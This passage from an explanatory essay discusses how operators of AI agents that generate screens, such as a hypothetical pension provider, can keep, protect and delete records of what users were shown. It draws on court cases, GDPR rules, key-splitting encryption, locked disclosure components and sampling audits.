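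OpenAI had offered to search the 20 million anonymised conversations and produce only those that involved the publishers, but Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. District Judge Sidney Stein found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

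Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with each user's name replaced by a number, and New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The publishers' experts work under court restrictions that didn't bind AOL's readers, so the risk of identification is smaller. But a long conversation usually reveals more than a search.

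In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports in *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). In November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main claims, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If the accusation is true, an early search might have given the publishers what they needed from far fewer strangers' conversations. Likewise, a pension provider that can find one saver's panels can put a legal hold on those alone and go on deleting the rest.

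Individual users' chats have also been used against them in court. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot logs cited in 12 cases over two years, a count that misses any logs the parties obtained but never presented. In one case, a teenager had sued social media companies over his mental health. The companies' lawyers put into the public record a question he had asked ChatGPT about his father's remarks on a settlement, which mainly harmed his privacy. In another, a salesman in Michigan had asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted. His log helped to expose him, and the judge found compelling evidence that he was intentionally holding back information and awarded his former employer legal fees.

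The law gives these conversations little protection. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read roughly 31 documents recording exchanges in which Heppner, a fraud defendant, worked on his defence with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what he typed. Rakoff also quoted the January ruling against OpenAI, which found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to a company and that it "retains in the normal course of its business". On that reasoning, an operator that starts keeping all its panels may weaken its customers' claim to privacy in them.

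A log can reveal a lot about someone without proving much. Jonathan Rinderknecht stood trial in 2026 on a charge of starting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reported that jurors heard he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a burning city. California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* reported that the judge told them his ChatGPT records were not evidence of the central arson claims. The jury voted 10–2 for the defence, according to TechSpot (2026).

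Such logs often come from the user's own devices. FBI agents seized Heppner's devices when they searched his home, and a defence lawyer told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree when police ask to look through their phones. Investigators can therefore still obtain a record if it is moved from the operator to the user.

### When the recording itself is unlawful

Session replay can capture more than a website's owner intends. In 2017 researchers at Princeton found that a recorder on the website of the American pharmacy chain Walgreens was sending patients' prescriptions and medical conditions to an outside company, although Walgreens had tried to mask sensitive fields.

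Visitors have sued over such recordings under wiretap laws written for telephones. California's law allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. If all 200,000 of the pension provider's savers lived in California and it unlawfully recorded each of them once, their claims would total $1 billion, far more than the exit charges it hoped to defend.

In Javier v. Assurance IQ, a company was sued over a recording meant to prove consent. Florentino Javier asked for an insurance quote on a website in 2019, and ActiveProspect's TrustedForm software recorded his whole visit as a video. Firms buy such recordings because American telemarketing law can require them to show that a customer agreed to their calls. At the end of the form, the page told Javier that pressing "View My Quote" meant accepting a privacy policy. By then the software had recorded everything he had typed.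 In 2022 a federal appeals court held that California's law requires consent before the recording begins, so agreeing afterwards was not enough.

The pension provider could avoid this mistake by asking for consent when the saver opens the agent. The provider would also be safer running the recorder itself. When Javier's case returned to the trial court, the judge treated ActiveProspect as an outsider listening in because it could use the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Other California judges have treated a recording company as a tool of the website.

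Some of these suits fail for lack of harm. In Popa v. Microsoft (2025), the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over a recorded visit to a pet shop's website, because the visitor had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue in federal court. A provider that recorded savers' balances and family details would be less likely to succeed with that defence.

### Satisfying both halves of the GDPR

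The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes duties that seem to conflict. Under Article 5, a firm may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (minimisation), and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). It must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. Under Article 7, a firm that relies on a customer's consent must be able to prove that the customer gave it.

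Firms can get into trouble for keeping too much or too little. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million for keeping tenants' financial records in an archive that had no way to delete them. The company fought the fine in court. A firm that deleted everything would avoid this problem but might be unable to prove what a customer had agreed to.

Most of the conflict disappears once the firm states a narrow purpose. If the purpose is to prove what a saver was told when she committed $50,000, the firm needs to keep the panel she approved, but not a video of everything else she did that afternoon. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took this approach to consent in its 2020 guidelines. It suggested keeping information about the session in which the customer consented, with a copy of what she was told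 at the time. Showing that the website was correctly set up would not be enough. But the Board also warned that the duty to prove consent shouldn't lead to excessive additional data processing.

A retention plan for the pension provider might look like this. The periods are invented, and the provider would have to justify each one in writing.

| Record | Kept for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The panel a saver approved, with its layout and scroll position | Six years, if she can sue for that long | To prove what she was shown |
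| Panels she viewed in the 90 days before approving | The same | To preserve what may have persuaded her |
| All other panels | 90 days | To handle complaints and find faults |
| A random 1% of all panels, with names and balances removed | Two years | To find patterns |

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, except to the extent that a firm needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. Under Article 18, a person can also require a firm to keep data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. The saver could have used Article 18 to preserve her own record, provided she asked before the provider deleted it.

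### Fewer records, for less time

If one panel in 50 leads to a transfer, the provider would keep long-term records of 40,000 approvals over two years instead of two million panels. Fixed code should decide which panels to keep, for instance every panel on which the saver pressed an approve button, because a model asked to judge which panels are important could miss some.

This plan gives less protection to people who don't act. Suppose a panel leaves out a cheaper fund, so the saver stays in her current one. She might lose more than $2,000 over the years, but because she approved nothing, the operator deletes the record after 90 days. The same problem arises when an agent tells a benefits claimant she doesn't qualify and she never applies. Operators should therefore count some refusals and discouraging answers as high-stakes too.

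A short default period works only if people can discover the harm in time. The exit charge would appear on the saver's next statement. If that arrived on day 80, she would have ten days to notice the charge and complain before an ordinary 90-day record expired. The provider could start the 90 days when it sends the statement, and warn her before deleting the record. OpenAI's 30-day limit is much harder on a user who learns of a loss late, but it also limits the deleted chats a thief could find to the last 30 days.

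### Locking records and destroying the keys

Encryption lets the provider keep a record that is hard to read without the key. It does little good if the key is on the same server, because a thief who gets in may take both. The provider can instead split the key among several holders, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, the key can be split so that any two of three holders can rebuild it, but one alone learns nothing about it.

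The simplest version uses a straight line. The key is the height of the line at step zero, and each holder receives its height at one later step. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at every step:

| Holder | Step | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Pension provider | 1 | 10 |
| Saver | 2 | 13 |
| Pensions ombudsman | 3 | 16 |

The saver and the ombudsman can see that the line rises by 3 from step 2 to step 3, so they can follow it back to its starting height, 7. The provider knows only that the line passes through 10 at step 1. A line through that point could start at any height, so the provider learns nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents partial guesses.

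With a divided key, an employee can't browse savers' panels, and the saver can open her record with the ombudsman's help even if the provider refuses. If she loses her phone, the provider and the ombudsman can still open the record together. But the provider could have kept a readable copy when it drew the panel. It can also delete the encrypted file, leaving the other holders nothing to open. The division protects savers less against subpoenas than against theft, because a court can order two holders to cooperate.

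A firm can also delete a record by destroying its encryption key. A firm that stores millions of records usually has copies in backups that it can't easily edit. If it encrypts each record with a separate key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable at once. Engineers call this crypto-shredding. Deleting an entry from a hash chain would break the chain, but if the hashes cover the encrypted records, the chain still passes its check after a key is destroyed.

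The method fails if someone has kept a copy of the key, or if the provider once stored the record without encryption. A future advance in code-breaking could also make old files readable again. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority said only that such techniques come close to the effect of erasure. The method is also dangerous in a lawsuit, because an employee could make two million panels unreadable with one command. A legal hold on the files therefore has to cover the keys as well.

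### Leaving the content with the user

The provider could go further and keep only a hash of each panel, while the saver's phone stores the panel itself. If she sued, she would produce the file and the court would compare its hash with the provider's. Neither side could alter the panel unnoticed, and a thief who broke into the provider's server would find only hashes.

A thief who knows the panel's standard layout could use the hash to work out the balance and charge, by trying every plausible combination until one matched. To prevent this, the phone should add a long random number to the file before hashing it and keep the number with the panel. The hash the provider holds would then be almost meaningless without her copy.

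If she loses her copy, the evidence of what the panel showed is lost too. Suppose ten savers had panels that hid the exit charge, and three of them replaced their phones without moving the files. The provider's hashes would prove that those three received some panel at a certain time, but not whether it showed the charge. Families face the same problem when someone dies and nobody can unlock the phone. A regulator with two million hashes could not tell how often the charge was out of view without asking savers for their files one at a time.

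A saver can also delete her copy if it shows the charge in bold above the button, then say that her phone broke. She had no duty to preserve the file until she planned to sue, and the provider has no copy to contradict her. A provider that expects to bear the burden of producing evidence would be foolish to leave its only proof with her.

A sensible compromise is for the provider to also store a copy, encrypted with a key divided as above. Whoever saved the record then doesn't need to look after a file for years, and the provider can't read the copy on its own. This is worth the extra trouble for an approval involving $50,000, but a hash, or no record at all, would do for a panel that suggests a restaurant.

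### Disclosures the model can't change

The provider would need fewer records if the important part of the panel never varied. A locked disclosure is a component whose words, position and appearance come from fixed code, inside a page that a model otherwise generates. In a component system like A2UI, the pension app could offer the model a single "approve transfer" component that works as follows:

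1. The model names the component and the two funds. It can't request an approve button in any other way.
2. The component gets the exit charge from the provider's fee table and calculates it in dollars.
3. It displays the charge directly above the button, in type at least as large as the rest of the panel.
4. The button stays inactive until the charge has loaded and both are within the visible area.
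5. When the saver presses it, the app logs the component's version and the amount displayed.

An engineer can then testify about the component, as Eventbrite's engineer did about its checkout page, and an expert for the saver can test the component. The provider needs to keep only a copy of each version and a short log entry for each approval.

Legislators have long fixed parts of commercial screens and forms in this way. American credit card offers must set out their interest rates and fees in a standard table, with the main rate in large type. EU law requires traders to label a button that commits a consumer to pay with words that make this unmistakable. In Fuhrmann-2 (C-249/21, 2022), a man had booked hotel rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button marked "complete booking" in German. The EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count towards meeting the requirement.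 Under such a rule, a judge can decide whether the button complies without reconstructing the rest of the page.

The rest of the page can still mislead. The model might write "Most savers pay nothing to switch" just above the locked component, and the log entry would not include that sentence. In a free-form page, model-written code could also cover the disclosure or push it off the screen, so the app would have to draw it separately on top of the page. A saver who has seen the same grey box on twenty panels may also no longer read it. In a 2015 study that used brain scans, Anderson and colleagues found that people's visual response to a security warning dropped sharply the second time they saw it.

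A locked component also discloses only what its designers thought of. It would probably have settled the pension case, which concerns one known charge, but it would not help a saver who complains that the agent compared her fund with the wrong one.

### Testing many screens

Outsiders can find out a lot about what an operator showed its users without access to its records. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and the policy group Groundwork Collaborative tested the grocery service Instacart with 437 volunteers in four American cities. Volunteers in each group added the same products from the same shop to their online baskets at the same time and recorded the prices. About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price. The highest price for a product was on average 13% above the lowest, and in some cases 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost some volunteers $3.99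 and others $4.79.

Because everyone looked at the same moment, ordinary price changes during the day couldn't explain the differences. But the screens didn't show why one person got the higher price. Instacart said that the tests were random and didn't use personal data, which the volunteers couldn't check. It ended the tests after the results came out in December. The researchers found the differences with a few hundred volunteers and no access to the company's files, but volunteers are not a random sample of shoppers, so the percentages may not hold for all customers.

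Volunteers could test the pension agent in the same way, by asking the same question at the same agreed minute and filming their screens. Using their real accounts would make the test realistic but would also reveal their balances to the researchers. To limit what the researchers see, software on each phone could send only the position of the exit charge and the time it came into view.

Test accounts avoid the privacy problem because the savers are invented. But an operator may recognise the accounts and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. A regulator should therefore use both methods and investigate any difference between the results.

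The provider can also keep a sample of its own panels, as in the last row of the retention plan. Software must choose the panels at random as it draws them on screen, before anyone knows which will cause trouble. If 3% of a random 1,000 panels hide the charge, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 4%, which is precise enough for most supervisors. Rare faults need a larger sample. If a fault affects one panel in 10,000, or 200 of the provider's two million, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of catching it at least once, compared with 86% for a sample of 20,000, which is 1% of all panels.

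### Why a sample doesn't settle one person's case

The saver's lawyer can't simply point to a volunteer's panel, because two people with the same task may get quite different screens. In Kim and colleagues' study of Maru, the system that carries a user's preferences from one generated screen to the next, each of the 12 participants did one assigned task with Maru and another with a version that lacked this memory. With either version, the first layouts participants got for the same task were of the same type only about half the time.

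The screens then developed differently. In the task about careers and graduate schools, all six people without the memory ended up with a table, while the six who used Maru ended up with four types of layout, including maps and tabs. In the picnic-planning task, there were six types with Maru and four without. The memory kept screens closer to what each person wanted, but it also made people's screens less alike. If this holds for larger groups, one user's screen will reveal less about another's as agents get better at remembering their users.

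Maru doesn't make one user's screens predictable either. Kim and colleagues measured whether people approved of a screen, not whether it stayed the same. Maru stores preferences as rules, and the average number in force rose from about 15 in the first quarter of a session to over 100 in the last. Some rules carried over into tasks where they didn't belong. One participant who had moved on from the cost of living to research labs kept getting screens arranged around housing. Another was pleased that, once she had asked for safety information, it "now always includes it". A saver might similarly ask for charges always to appear at the top. But a model decides which rules to apply each time, so her request would be weaker evidence that the charges appeared there than a locked component would be. An investigator would also need the list of rules in force when the agent drew her panel.

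Even an excellent sample of very similar panels cannot establish what a particular saver's panel showed. If 97% of the sample shows the exit charge, that figure would be the same whether her panel was one of the 97% or one of the 3%. A screenshot of her panel can settle the matter because it would look different in the two cases. If judges accepted the percentage as enough, every saver in the 3% would lose, including those with honest complaints, and the provider would have no reason to keep individual records.

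Courts sometimes decide individual claims from a sample. In Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), workers at a pork plant in Iowa sued for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which their employer had not recorded. Their expert analysed 744 videotaped observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in one part of the plant and about 21 in another. The US Supreme Court allowed them to rely on these averages because each worker could have used the same study in an individual suit. The workers did similar jobs in similar gear, so an average was a fair estimate for each of them. An average is much less useful for the pension panels, because in each case the charge was either in view or not.

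A regulator could still use the sample to calculate what the provider owes in total. If 3% of 40,000 transfers included a $2,000 charge that the provider didn't properly disclose, it would owe 1,200 savers a total of $2.4 million. Without individual records, the regulator could only divide the money equally among all 40,000 savers, at $60 each. Each of the 1,200 would still be owed $1,940, and the other 38,800 would each receive $60 they weren't owed.
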